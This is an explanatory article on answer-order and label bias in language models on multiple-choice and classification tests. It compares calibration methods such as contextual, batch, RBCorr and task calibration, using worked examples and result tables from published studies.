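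Asking Llama to reason before answering raised its accuracy from 59.1% to 65.6%, but the flip rate, the share of questions on which it changed its answer, stayed close to 54%. The standard deviation of accuracy across letters fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, so the model's errors no longer depended much on the position of the right answer.

Hanna and Feng also tried showing one option at a time and asking for a score from 0 to 100. This prevents order effects, but the models often gave several options the same score. For 5% to 21% of MMLU questions, depending on the model, the rule for breaking ties determined whether the answer was correct.

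### Order effects in current models

The swings were once enormous. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Falcon-40B-Instruct scored 38.3% on MMLU when every right answer was at A and 69.1% when every right answer was at D. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst position, with the models' extended thinking modes switched off:

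| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, although the trend is uneven. When answering directly in English, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had nearly twice the gap of the 8-billion-parameter version. Writing out reasoning reduced the gap for most models, and DeepSeek-V3.2's extended thinking mode nearly removed it. English results may not hold in other languages. GPT-5.2, for example, had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese.

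For newer models, part of the apparent order effect is random variation. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions in four rotations, and asked the first rotation twice:

| Model | Flip rate over four orders | Disagreement between two identical prompts | Disagreement between two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
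| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Most of Luna's high flip rate would probably have appeared without reordering the options. Luna was the only one of the three models whose answers changed clearly more often when the options were reordered than when the same prompt was repeated, and Ok and colleagues detected no bias towards particular letters in any of them. If a model answers inconsistently, its flip rate therefore needs to be compared with how often its answers change when the same prompt is repeated.

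Small effects on easy tests are also weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options on a law school admission test and found no meaningful effect on the performance of eight reasoning models. But GPT-5 got 98.8% of the questions right in the original order, which left little room for an order effect to show.

*Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) examined this problem with 24,000 calls to four commercial models, using every possible ordering of the options for questions from five MMLU subjects. Position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Tamba argues that finding no bias above that range means "not measurable, not unbiased". The flip limit supports this, since a model with 98% accuracy on four options can flip on at most 8% of questions. The lower bound seems less general,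 because Khan and colleagues found a clear preference for certain positions in a model with 49% accuracy.

Questions without a right answer avoid the ceiling effect. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asks models to choose between policies in invented crises and randomises the order of the options each time. On arms control decisions with two options, GPT chose the second option 62% of the time and Claude 55%, while Gemini split its choices evenly. In another set of two-option decisions, all three models were within half a percentage point of an even split. Strong models can therefore still favour one position, but this bias depends on the questions.

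## How calibration methods work

A calibration method estimates the model's prior, the probability it gives each label before taking the item's content into account, and removes that prior from the label scores. Most methods remove it in nearly the same way. They differ mainly in where the estimate comes from, and this determines which biases they can correct.

### Dividing out the prior

The basic rule divides each label's probability by its prior, and the label with the highest result becomes the answer:

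corrected score = P(label | item) / prior of the label

Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms, so the rule also has this form:

log corrected score = log P(label | item) − log prior of the label

With two labels, the rule simply moves the cut-off. Let p be the probability of Yes for an item and q the prior of Yes, so that No has 1 − p and 1 − q. The corrected answer is Yes if:

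p / q > (1 − p) / (1 − q)

Multiplying out gives p − pq > q − pq, which simplifies to p > q, so the cut-off moves from 0.50 to the prior.

The model that answered Yes to all four items in the earlier example shows the effect. If its prior is 0.75 for Yes and 0.25 for No, the correction gives:

| Sentence | P(Yes) | Yes score | No score | Corrected P(Yes) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia managed to open the safe. | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.75 | Yes |
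| Omar remembered to lock the door. | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Lena failed to catch the train. | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.44 | No |
| Juan forgot to post the letter. | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.33 | No |

All four answers are now right. The corrected probabilities are the two scores rescaled to add up to 1. The correction subtracts the same amount, log(0.75/0.25) or about 1.10, from each item's log-odds, so the items keep their original order. Any cut-off between 0.70 and 0.80 works for these items, so the estimate doesn't have to be exact.

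A tester can also remove only part of the prior. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, describe a system that chooses among fixed options by reading a model's next-token probabilities. It raises the prior to a power before dividing:

corrected score = P(label | item) / (prior of the label)^strength

A strength of 0 leaves the scores unchanged, and a strength of 1 removes the whole prior. Zhang and colleagues use 0.75, which they chose by checking 230 combinations of model and question against the correct answers. In the four-item example, this strength would put the cut-off at about 0.695, so Lena's sentence, which scores 0.70, would wrongly get a Yes. A partial correction makes more sense when the estimated prior probably contains some real evidence, because removing the whole prior would then overcorrect.

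Testers usually rescale the label probabilities to add up to 1 before correcting them. Rescaling hides how much probability the model originally gave the labels, so Zhang and colleagues record that total first. With gpt-oss-20b, the answers looked plausible even though a fault in the prompt format had left the labels with a total probability of 0.000, and dividing by a prior can't fix such a fault.

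### Priors from stand-in texts

Contextual calibration, the method of Zhao and colleagues, estimates the prior by removing the item from the prompt:

1. Put "N/A" where the item should go, and record the probability of each label.
2. Do the same with the word "MASK" in square brackets, and again with nothing at all.
3. Average the three results to get the prior.
4. Divide the label probabilities of every real item by this prior.

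If the three inputs gave Yes probabilities of 0.78, 0.74 and 0.73, the prior would be 0.75, as in the table above.

Zhao and colleagues derived the method from a standard way of adjusting a classifier's outputs, which multiplies the probabilities by a matrix W and adds a vector b:

adjusted scores = W × probabilities + b

Engineers normally learn W and b from labelled examples, but a zero-shot tester has none. Zhao and colleagues instead chose values that give every label the same score on a neutral input. They set b to zero and W to a diagonal matrix whose entries are 1 divided by each label's probability on that input. If those probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, both labels get a score of 1.

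The method needs no data beyond the prompt and only takes three extra model runs, however many items the test has. But each estimate is valid for only one prompt, so a tester who changes the instruction or the solved examples has to make a new estimate.

The tester also has to decide how much of the item to replace. If the tester replaces only the first sentence of "Nadia managed to open the safe. Did Nadia open the safe?", the prior includes any expectation that the question itself raises, such as that people in stories about safes usually open them. Zhao and colleagues made a similar choice for factual prompts, replacing only the subject, as in "N/A was born in".

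Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased model would split its probability evenly when the input has no content. This is reasonable for film reviews, but less so for natural language inference with three labels. An empty premise neither entails nor contradicts most hypotheses, so "neutral" is arguably the right answer, and a model that prefers it may not be biased.

Domain-context calibration keeps the division but replaces "N/A" with random words from the test's own texts. Fei and colleagues designed it to capture the pull of a subject's vocabulary, such as the preference for "hate" that GPT-J showed after random words from tweets. The procedure is:

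1. Collect all the words in the unlabelled test items, and work out the average length of an item.
2. Draw random words from this collection to make a text of that length.
3. Put the text where the item should go, and record the label probabilities.
4. Repeat this for 20 random texts, and average the results:

prior of the label = (1/20) × sum over random texts of P(label | random text)

For the four-item test, a random text might read "safe the forgot Lena to door". It keeps the test's vocabulary but not the structure that shows who did what. Verbs such as "managed" and "failed" would appear about equally often across the 20 texts, so their effects should roughly cancel. If the test had many more verbs of one kind, the prior would include some of the real evidence from those verbs.

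The length of the random texts matters too. Fei and colleagues tested this by collecting the longest and shortest items from 24 datasets. Calibration worked better on long items with long random texts, and on short items with short ones. For tests that pair a premise with a hypothesis, the tester makes one random text for the premise and another for the hypothesis. The tester needs the test's texts but not their labels, and has to run the model 20 extra times for each prompt.

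### Priors from the test items

Batch calibration dispenses with stand-in texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, estimate the prior by averaging the label probabilities over a batch of M real, unlabelled items:

prior of the label = (1/M) × sum over the M items of P(label | item)

The prior in the table is 0.75, the average of the four test items' probabilities (0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60). The tester already has these probabilities, so the method needs no extra model runs.

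Zhou and colleagues also describe the method as subtracting each label's mean log-probability. The two versions differ slightly because the mean of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the mean. For the four items, averaging log-probabilities moves the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.77, and all four answers are still right.

The tester can wait until the model has judged every item or update the prior along the way. After n batches, the update is:

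new prior = n/(n + 1) × old prior + 1/(n + 1) × average of the new batch

In the running version, for example, if three batches have given a prior of 0.75 and the fourth averages 0.71, the new prior is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.71 = 0.74. In tests with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, about 10 unlabelled items were enough for a good estimate. Zhang and colleagues use the running version and keep a separate prior for each question and each order of the options.

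Batch calibration treats any lopsidedness in the average output as bias, which is right only if the correct answers are roughly balanced. The simple model of evidence plus preference makes this clear. If every item carries evidence of the same strength, for or against Yes, the average log-odds are:

average log-odds = preference + (share of Yes items − share of No items) × strength of the evidence

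If Yes is the right answer to half the items and No to the other half, the evidence cancels out in the average and only the preference remains. In the original Nadia example, the preference was 1.52 and the strength of the evidence was 0.67. If Yes were the right answer to 90% of such items, the average would be about 2.06, which corresponds to a cut-off of 0.89. "Nadia managed to open the safe", at 0.90, would barely exceed the cut-off, and a Yes item with slightly weaker evidence would get the answer No.

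RBCorr, the method of Bhatt and Ivanova, avoids this problem by averaging over a set in which each label is correct equally often. For each label, the tester computes the mean log-probability over this set and subtracts it from the label's log-probability on every other item:

corrected score = log P(label | item) − mean log P(label) over the balanced set

If the balanced set consisted of the four items in the table, the means would be −0.30 for Yes and −1.51 for No. The difference of 1.21 gives the same cut-off of 0.77 as batch calibration with log-probabilities, because that batch is already balanced.

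Bhatt and Ivanova tried sets of 20 to 1,000 items and found that 100 gave stable results, with only marginal gains from larger sets. The tester uses the correct answers only to balance the set, but the score still depends on labelled data, so the test as a whole is not strictly zero-shot, even though the prompt may contain no solved examples. A variant of batch calibration also uses labels. It multiplies the prior by an adjustable strength before subtracting it, and the tester picks the strength between −5 and 5 that gives the best accuracy on labelled items.

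Reusing a correction from another test rarely works, although it would save the labelling. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections estimated for one model, dataset or prompt format to another, changing only one at a time. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. About 10% of transfers between models or prompt formats succeeded, and 22% of those between datasets.

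### Labels of more than one token

Most calibration methods assume that each label is a single token. For longer labels, Zhao and colleagues used only the first token, which cannot distinguish "very positive" from "very negative". Using the probability of the whole label brings back the length problem from the bulldozer example.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense address both problems with normalized contextual calibration. It first replaces the probability of a label with n tokens by the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

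normalized P(label | item) = P(label | item)^(1/n)

The method then computes the same quantity for five neutral inputs: an empty string, a single space, "N/A", "[MASK]" and "Lorem ipsum". It averages the five values to get the prior, then divides by the prior as before.

The bulldozer example shows what normalization changes. With the log-probabilities from the PMI calculation, its short phrase as the only neutral input, and five tokens in the longer answer, the scores would be:

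- **"strong":** −3.0 + 2.5 = −0.5
- **"someone who pushes past objections":** (−10.5 + 16.0) / 5 = 1.1

The longer answer wins, as it did with PMI, but its score is now 1.1 instead of 5.5. Without normalization, a long label can get a huge score from small increases in its token probabilities. If an irrelevant input raised the probability of each token in a 70-token label by 10%, the label's total probability would rise by a factor of about 790.

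Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense demonstrated this with an extreme case. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for the sentiment of "This product has completely changed my life for the better!", after three solved examples. The options were five ordinary labels and the famous opening passage of *A Tale of Two Cities*. These are the probabilities after rescaling, leaving out three labels that always stayed below 0.01:

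| Label | No correction | Length only | Prior only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very positive (correct) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| positive | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Correcting only for length favours the passage because the model can predict most of its words, and dividing only by the prior favours it because its prior is small. Applying both corrections gives the right answer.

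For single-token labels, length normalization has no effect, so the method is the same as contextual calibration with five neutral inputs instead of three. For longer labels, the method requires the probability of every token in every label, but commercial services that return probabilities often return only those of the 20 most likely tokens. Testers can add the same length normalization to domain-context or batch calibration.

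### Clusters instead of a prior

Prototypical calibration looks for groups in the model's outputs instead of estimating a prior. Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, found that the best cut-off varied with the model and the prompt, so they set out to find it from the outputs themselves:

1. Run the model on unlabelled items from the same task, and record the log-probability of every label for each item.
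2. Assume that items with the same right answer form a bell-shaped cloud of scores, and fit one cloud per label. The fitting procedure, called expectation-maximization, alternates between estimating which cloud each item belongs to and recalculating the centre and spread of each cloud.
3. Match the clouds to the labels. The best match is the one with the highest total when each label's average log-probability in its own cloud is added up.
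4. Repeat the fit from 100 random starting points, and keep the one with the highest total in step 3.
5. Give each test item the label of the cloud that makes its scores most likely.

The four-item test is too small for a reliable fit, but it can illustrate the matching. Suppose one cloud contains the items at 0.90 and 0.80, and the other contains those at 0.70 and 0.60. Labeling the first cloud Yes and the second No gives a total of −1.22, while the reverse gives −2.39. The first match is used because its total is higher, even though the model prefers Yes in both clouds.

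The fit also estimates what share of the items belongs to each cloud. Han and colleagues ignore these shares in step 5, because the mix of answers in the unlabelled items may differ from the mix in the test. The method therefore depends less on a balanced set of items than batch calibration does, although a balanced set still gave them the best results.

The unlabelled items can come from an existing dataset, or the model can write them itself. The number of items the method needs is less clear. Han and colleagues found that a small set was enough, and that even a handful of items gave acceptable results on three two-label tests. Zhou and colleagues needed more than 500 items for stable results with PaLM 2-S.

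### Comparing the whole item with its parts

The methods described so far apply the same correction to every item, but a model may also be biased by part of a particular item. For example, it may accept "Nadia opened the safe" because the sentence sounds plausible, regardless of the premise.

*Task Calibration* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) checked Mistral 7B for this bias by giving it only the premise or only the hypothesis of items from three inference tests. With half the item missing, the model should have answered "not entailment", but it often answered "entailment". On SciTail, a test based on science questions, more than 90% of its wrong answers to full items matched its answers to the hypothesis alone.

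Their method, task calibration, asks the model about each item three times: with both sentences, with the premise alone and with the hypothesis alone. The score of each label is:

score = P(label | both) × log( P(label | both)² / (P(label | premise) × P(label | hypothesis)) )

The formula comes from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Li and colleagues take the information both sentences together give about the label and subtract half the information each gives alone. The label's overall prior cancels out, so the method needs no neutral inputs.

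Suppose the premise is "Nadia failed to open the safe" and the hypothesis is "Nadia opened the safe". In this invented example, a model judges whether the premise entails the hypothesis:

| Label | Both sentences | Premise alone | Hypothesis alone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 × log(0.49 / 0.54) = −0.07 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 × log(0.09 / 0.04) = 0.24 |

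Correction changes the answer from Yes to No. With the hypothesis alone, the model gave Yes a probability close to 1. Adding the premise lowered that probability, so the premise counts as evidence for No.

Task calibration requires no labels or extra texts, but it needs three model runs per item instead of one. It can also handle tasks with only one text. To test for hate speech, Li and colleagues used the text as the premise and "the text expresses hate speech" as the hypothesis. A tester can combine the method with others, for example by applying batch calibration to all three sets of probabilities before calculating the score.

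### Rotated, shifted and curved boundaries

Zhou and colleagues compare calibration methods by the boundary each produces between two answers. On a graph with the probability of Yes on the horizontal axis and the probability of No on the vertical axis, the boundary without calibration is the diagonal through the origin, where the two probabilities are equal. The model answers Yes to items below the line and No to those above it.

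Contextual calibration divides each answer's probability by its prior, which rotates this line around the origin. If the prior for Yes is 0.75, an item gets the answer Yes only when its probability of Yes is more than three times its probability of No. Subtracting the priors instead shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. With the same prior, the probability of Yes must then exceed the probability of No by at least 0.50.

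Zhou and colleagues describe domain-context and batch calibration as shifts, but this description depends partly on whether the graph plots probabilities or their logarithms. Dividing a probability by a constant subtracts a constant from its logarithm, so a rotation on a graph of probabilities is a shift on a graph of log-probabilities.

When the two label probabilities add up to 1, the rotated and shifted boundaries also give the same answers, because both put the cut-off at the prior. They can disagree when other words take some of the probability. Suppose the model assigns 0.40 to Yes and 0.05 to No for an item. The rotated boundary gives Yes because the ratio of the two probabilities, 8, is high enough, but the shifted boundary gives No because their difference, 0.35, is too small.

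Division and subtraction can also disagree when there are three or more labels:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the item | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Probability divided by prior | 0.75 | 1.31 | 2.00 |
| Probability minus prior | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Division picks "contradiction", whose probability has doubled from a low base, while subtraction picks "neutral". Zhao and colleagues tried both and found that division worked better for classification, while subtraction worked better when the answer could be any word. Division may do worse with open-ended answers because thousands of words have tiny priors, and a small error in a tiny prior can greatly inflate that word's score.

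Prototypical calibration can produce a curved boundary because its clouds may differ in spread. In a simplified version with one score per item, suppose the log-odds of Yes centre on 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4 for the Yes items, and on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8 for the No items. The method then answers Yes only when the original probability of Yes is between about 0.77 and 0.96, whereas a straight boundary would give a single cutoff. Scores above 0.96 are more likely under the wider No cloud than under the narrower Yes cloud, so the method answers No to the items where the model was most confident of Yes.

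Task calibration's cut-off varies with the probabilities that each sentence in a pair produces on its own. In the example of Nadia's failed attempt, the cut-off was about 0.77.

The table summarises the seven methods. The boundaries are those for two labels, and "shifted" refers to log-probabilities:

| Method | What it treats as bias | Data needed | Extra model runs | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
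| Contextual calibration | Label probabilities without an item | None | 3 per prompt | Rotated |
| Domain-context calibration | Label probabilities after random words from the test | Unlabelled texts | 20 per prompt | Shifted |
| Batch calibration | Average label probabilities over the test items | About 10 or more unlabelled items | None | Shifted |
| RBCorr | Average log-probabilities over a balanced set | About 100 labelled items | None beyond scoring the set | Shifted |
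| Normalized contextual calibration | Label probabilities per token without an item | None | 5 per label and prompt | Rotated |
| Prototypical calibration | The gap between the usual cut-off and the border between clusters | Unlabelled items, possibly over 500 | 1 per unlabelled item | Curved |
| Task calibration | Answers based on the premise or hypothesis alone | None | 2 per item | Different for each item |

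## When calibration helps and when it misleads

Calibration relies on an estimate of the model's bias toward certain answers. Methods that estimate this bias from a neutral input assume that the input really is neutral. Methods that average over the test items assume that each answer is correct equally often, or that the tester knows how often each one is correct. Both also assume that the bias is the same for every item. When one of these assumptions fails, calibration can turn right answers into wrong ones.

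### When "N/A" means something

Contextual calibration can mislead when a test compares two texts. "N/A" works as a stand-in for a film review, but an entailment test has two slots, and contextual calibration puts "N/A" in both. The model must then judge whether "N/A" follows from "N/A". Every statement entails itself, so "Yes" is a sensible answer. Zhou and colleagues found that such prompts do push the model's answer towards "entailment", and they report the same problem in other tests that compare texts, such as judging paraphrases.

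Calibration then treats this sensible answer as a bias. Suppose a model's real preference would put the cut-off for Yes at 0.60, but the matching strings raise the estimated prior to 0.90. The cut-off moves to 0.90, so a correct entailment that scores 0.85 is labelled No.

Contextual calibration can greatly reduce accuracy. On QNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question, it lowered PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9% with one solved example per label. In the same setting, domain-context calibration, which uses random words from the test as its stand-in, gave 65.6%, and batch calibration, which needs no stand-in, gave 82.5%. The matching strings may not fully explain the drop, because Zhou and colleagues describe the corrected scores as leaning towards entailment, whereas an inflated prior for entailment should push them away from it. Contextual calibration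 can also help on QNLI, since it raised the larger PaLM 2-L from 64.7% to 69.7%.

The choice of stand-in matters less for tests with a single text. Zhao and colleagues tried nine stand-ins on a zero-shot test of sorting news by topic, and all nine raised accuracy above the uncorrected 48.5%. The worst, "abc", gave 57.3%, and the average of their three standard inputs gave 66.5%.

He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, looked for neutral inputs that fit the prompt better. GPT-4 wrote a large set of meaningless texts, and a second model rated how naturally the prompt's answer line followed each one. "This is an example sentence." rated close to 1, while a row of slashes rated close to 0. They then adjusted about 0.1% of RoBERTa's parameters, instead of correcting its outputs, until it gave the labels more equal probabilities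 on the highest-rated texts. On a zero-shot topic test, this raised accuracy from 58.2% to 61.8%, while correcting the outputs lowered it to 54.1%. But accuracy improved only for the first few rounds of adjustment and then fell, as too much adjustment can make the model give the labels equal probabilities on every input.

### When the right answers are unbalanced

Batch calibration avoids stand-ins but takes the average of the real items as its prior. Suppose the right answer to all four items in a batch is Yes:

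| Sentence | P(Yes) | Uncorrected answer | Answer after batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia managed to open the safe. | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Lena managed to catch the train. | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| Omar remembered to lock the door. | 0.80 | Yes | No |
| Juan remembered to post the letter. | 0.78 | Yes | No |

The average is 0.83, so the last two items fall below the new cut-off, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The method has treated real support for Yes as a preference for Yes. This kind of error occurs whenever every item in a batch has the same correct label, because some items must fall below the average unless all the scores are equal.

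The answer to an item also depends on the other items in the batch. The sentence about Omar had the same probability of 0.80 in the earlier four-item test, but the cut-off there was 0.75, so the answer was Yes. A tester who uses the running version of the method should therefore shuffle the items first, because a file with all the Yes items at the top would make the early estimates of the prior misleading.

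Knowing the true share of each answer helps the tester set the cut-off. If three quarters of the correct answers are Yes, the tester can set it so that three quarters of the items lie above it. In the all-Yes batch, this rule would change no answers. However, it uses information from the answer key, and the tester should say so.

Some of batch calibration's losses fit this pattern. It lowered PaLM 2-S's zero-shot accuracy on CB, an inference test with three labels, from 85.7% to 67.9%. With one solved example per label, Zhou and colleagues' adjustable-strength variant raised accuracy on CB from 75.0% to 83.9% and on a paraphrase test from 68.6% to 74.3%, although the average gain over 13 tests was only one point. Subtracting the whole prior had evidently removed the wrong amount on those two tests. Unequal labels would have that effect, but so would other errors in the estimate.

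Balanced labels don't guarantee balanced answers. If nine of ten items score 0.90 and the tenth scores 0.10, the average is 0.82, so nine items are still above average and get Yes. *TriCalRAG* tested two models on four collections of computer logs in which exactly half the incidents were anomalies. Without examples in the prompt, the model called fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the incidents anomalies in five of the eight combinations of model and collection. Contextual calibration reduced the number of such combinations to three, but batch calibration raised it to six.

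### When the preference varies between items

A single prior can be right on average and wrong for most items. Suppose each sentence about Nadia comes with a remark from the user, and the model tends to agree with the remark:

| Sentence | User's remark | P(Yes) | Right answer | One prior for all items (0.70) | Separate priors (0.90 and 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia managed to open the safe. | "I think she opened it." | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
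| Nadia failed to open the safe. | "I think she opened it." | 0.85 | No | Yes | No |
| Nadia managed to open the safe. | "I think she didn't." | 0.60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nadia failed to open the safe. | "I think she didn't." | 0.40 | No | No | No |

With one prior, the model repeats the user's opinion and scores 50%. With a separate prior for each remark, all four answers are right. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses this variant of batch calibration as one of its baselines, averaging separately for each value of a known shortcut. For mathematics problems, the paper's version of contextual calibration keeps the opinion in the prompt and leaves out the solution. For both variants, the tester must know in advance which feature sways the model, and the batch variant also needs balanced labels within each group.

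In principle, the tester could estimate a prior for every item. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, a 2025 paper on few-shot prompts, warns that this can take far too much computation, because each estimate requires repeated sampling. But it adds that ignoring how the prior varies between items can lower performance.

*TriCalRAG* shows that a model's preference for one label can depend heavily on the test material. Llama 3.1 70B, tested without examples, labeled 91% of the incidents in one collection of logs as anomalies but 16% in another. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were skewed in the same direction as Llama's on all four collections, which suggests that the logs themselves contributed to the skew. A prior averaged over all four collections would have fit none of them well.

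Bhatt and Ivanova's attempts to reuse RBCorr's corrections, described earlier, tested the assumption on a larger scale. These are the full counts:

| Correction taken from | Transfers tested | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model in the same family | 1,008 | 105 | 10.4% |
| Another prompt format | 624 | 65 | 10.4% |
| Another dataset with the same type of question | 912 | 200 | 21.9% |

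On average, corrections from another model or prompt format barely changed accuracy and made the answers slightly more lopsided, while corrections from another dataset raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Transfers could also work in one direction and fail in the other. The 80% criterion for success is hard to meet when a model had little bias, because 80% of a tiny gain is easily lost in noise. The success rates may therefore make the corrections look more specific than they are. Even so, a test that mixes metaphors with entailments may need a separate prior for each.

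### How much accuracy the methods recover

In early tests, contextual calibration helped more with classifying topics than with inference. When Zhao and colleagues tested the largest GPT-3 model zero-shot in 2021, calibration raised accuracy on news topics from 43.9% to 73.9%, and on the 14-topic test from 22.0% to 59.7%. On CB, an inference test, accuracy rose from 30.4% to 48.2%. But on RTE, an entailment test with two labels, it stayed at 57.8%. That is not far above guessing, so the model's outputs may have contained little information about the right answer for calibration to recover.

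Zhou and colleagues compared four methods on 13 tests, most of which involve two texts. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Model and prompt | No correction | Contextual | Domain-context | Prototypical | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, zero-shot | 63.0 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 52.2 | 64.1 |
| PaLM 2-S, one example per label | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L, one example per label | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 81.1 |

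Batch calibration did best in every row, but it added 8.2 points for PaLM 2-S with solved examples and only 1.1 without them. Much of the reported benefit of calibration therefore comes from undoing biases that the examples introduce. The zero-shot average also combines large changes in both directions, since batch calibration gained 9.4 points on RTE and lost 17.9 on CB. On QNLI, PaLM 2-S scored 49.3% without examples, and no method changed that by more than about a point.

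Bhatt and Ivanova's 2026 comparison used the same few-shot prompts as their measurements of bias. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in per cent, and the change in points after each correction:

| Test | Version | No correction | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, short stories | Base | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| | Tuned | 86.6 | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| SNLI, inference | Base | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
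| | Tuned | 53.4 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| MultiNLI, inference | Base | 49.2 | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| | Tuned | 59.7 | +4.4 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
| MMLU, social science | Base | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| | Tuned | 72.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The instruction-tuned version gained much less. Across all ten tests, RBCorr changed its accuracy by between −0.4 and +5.8 points. Current models are nearly always instruction-tuned, and many are far larger, so gains like the 28.9 points on bAbI are unlikely to be typical of them.

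The loss on MMLU shows that calibration can create a bias. The base model's answers were spread almost evenly over the four letters, but contextual calibration raised their total variation distance from an even spread from 0.038 to 0.386. The letters A to D label particular options, so a model's preference among them when the question is only "N/A" may reveal little about how it treats real questions.

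On SNLI, contextual calibration raised the base model's accuracy the most but barely reduced its bias, from 0.333 to 0.304. RBCorr reduced the bias to 0.111 but raised accuracy by less than half as much. Choosing the correction that reduces bias the most therefore won't necessarily give the highest accuracy.

### Correcting each pair of sentences

Task calibration drops the assumption of a shared preference by comparing the model's answer to a premise and hypothesis with its answers to each alone. Li and colleagues tested it without examples on three small chat models. The table shows accuracy on their inference tests, in per cent, before and after correction:

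| Test | Items | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 56 | 60.7 → 82.1 | 46.4 → 55.4 | 39.3 → 83.9 |
| WNLI | 71 | 70.4 → 73.2 | 43.7 → 62.0 | 71.8 → 74.6 |
| RTE | 277 | 74.4 → 78.0 | 53.1 → 57.0 | 70.8 → 73.6 |
| SciTail | 2,126 | 60.5 → 64.3 | 39.9 → 63.4 | 61.9 → 64.3 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 74.8 → 77.8 | 49.5 → 64.8 | 72.7 → 78.5 |
| MultiNLI | at least 9,815 | 66.4 → 68.1 | 37.6 → 45.3 | 58.9 → 59.9 |

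Accuracy rose in all 18 cases, which no other method in the comparison achieved. But the most striking gains for Mistral and Phi-3 come from CB, the smallest test, with 56 items. Each item is worth 1.8 points, so Mistral's gain of 21.4 points is 12 more correct answers. Its gain on WNLI is two more. On the larger tests, these two models gained between 1.0 and 5.8 points. Contextual calibration also failed worst on CB, where it cut Phi-3's accuracy from 39.3% to 10.7%, or six correct answers.

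Task calibration wasn't always the best choice. On MultiNLI, Phi-3 scored 66.8% with domain-context calibration and 69.2% with batch calibration followed by task calibration. The same combination lowered Mistral's score on CB from 82.1% to 69.6%.

Calibration can also introduce many new errors even when it raises overall accuracy. Li and colleagues report that task calibration corrected 61% of the original model's wrong answers on QNLI. Their examples come from Phi-3, which got 27.3% of the items wrong. If the 61% also refers to Phi-3, calibration corrected the answers to about 17% of all items, yet accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. In that case, it must also have changed right answers to wrong ones on about 11% of items.

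### Unusual labels and diffusion models

In October 2026, Guo and Yuan extended the comparison to diffusion language models, which start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Three of their five models were diffusion models. All their prompts in this comparison included solved examples, and half the right answers were positive, which favours batch calibration.

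In the 45 cases where one label crowded out the other, batch calibration balanced the answers every time. Contextual and domain-context calibration each did so in 16 cases, and a form of PMI did so in four. Neutral inputs failed because they captured only part of the lean toward one label, and the rest appeared only when the prompt contained a real item. To measure the share captured, Guo and Yuan divided the log-odds after a neutral input by the average log-odds on real items. In the most extreme cases, contextual calibration never worked when this share was below 0.55, but it worked in four of the five cases where the share was at least 0.8.

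Batch calibration's advantage over contextual calibration was larger with four labels. When models sorted news into four topics, often using arbitrary labels such as "north" and "west", batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed cases and contextual calibration repaired 49.

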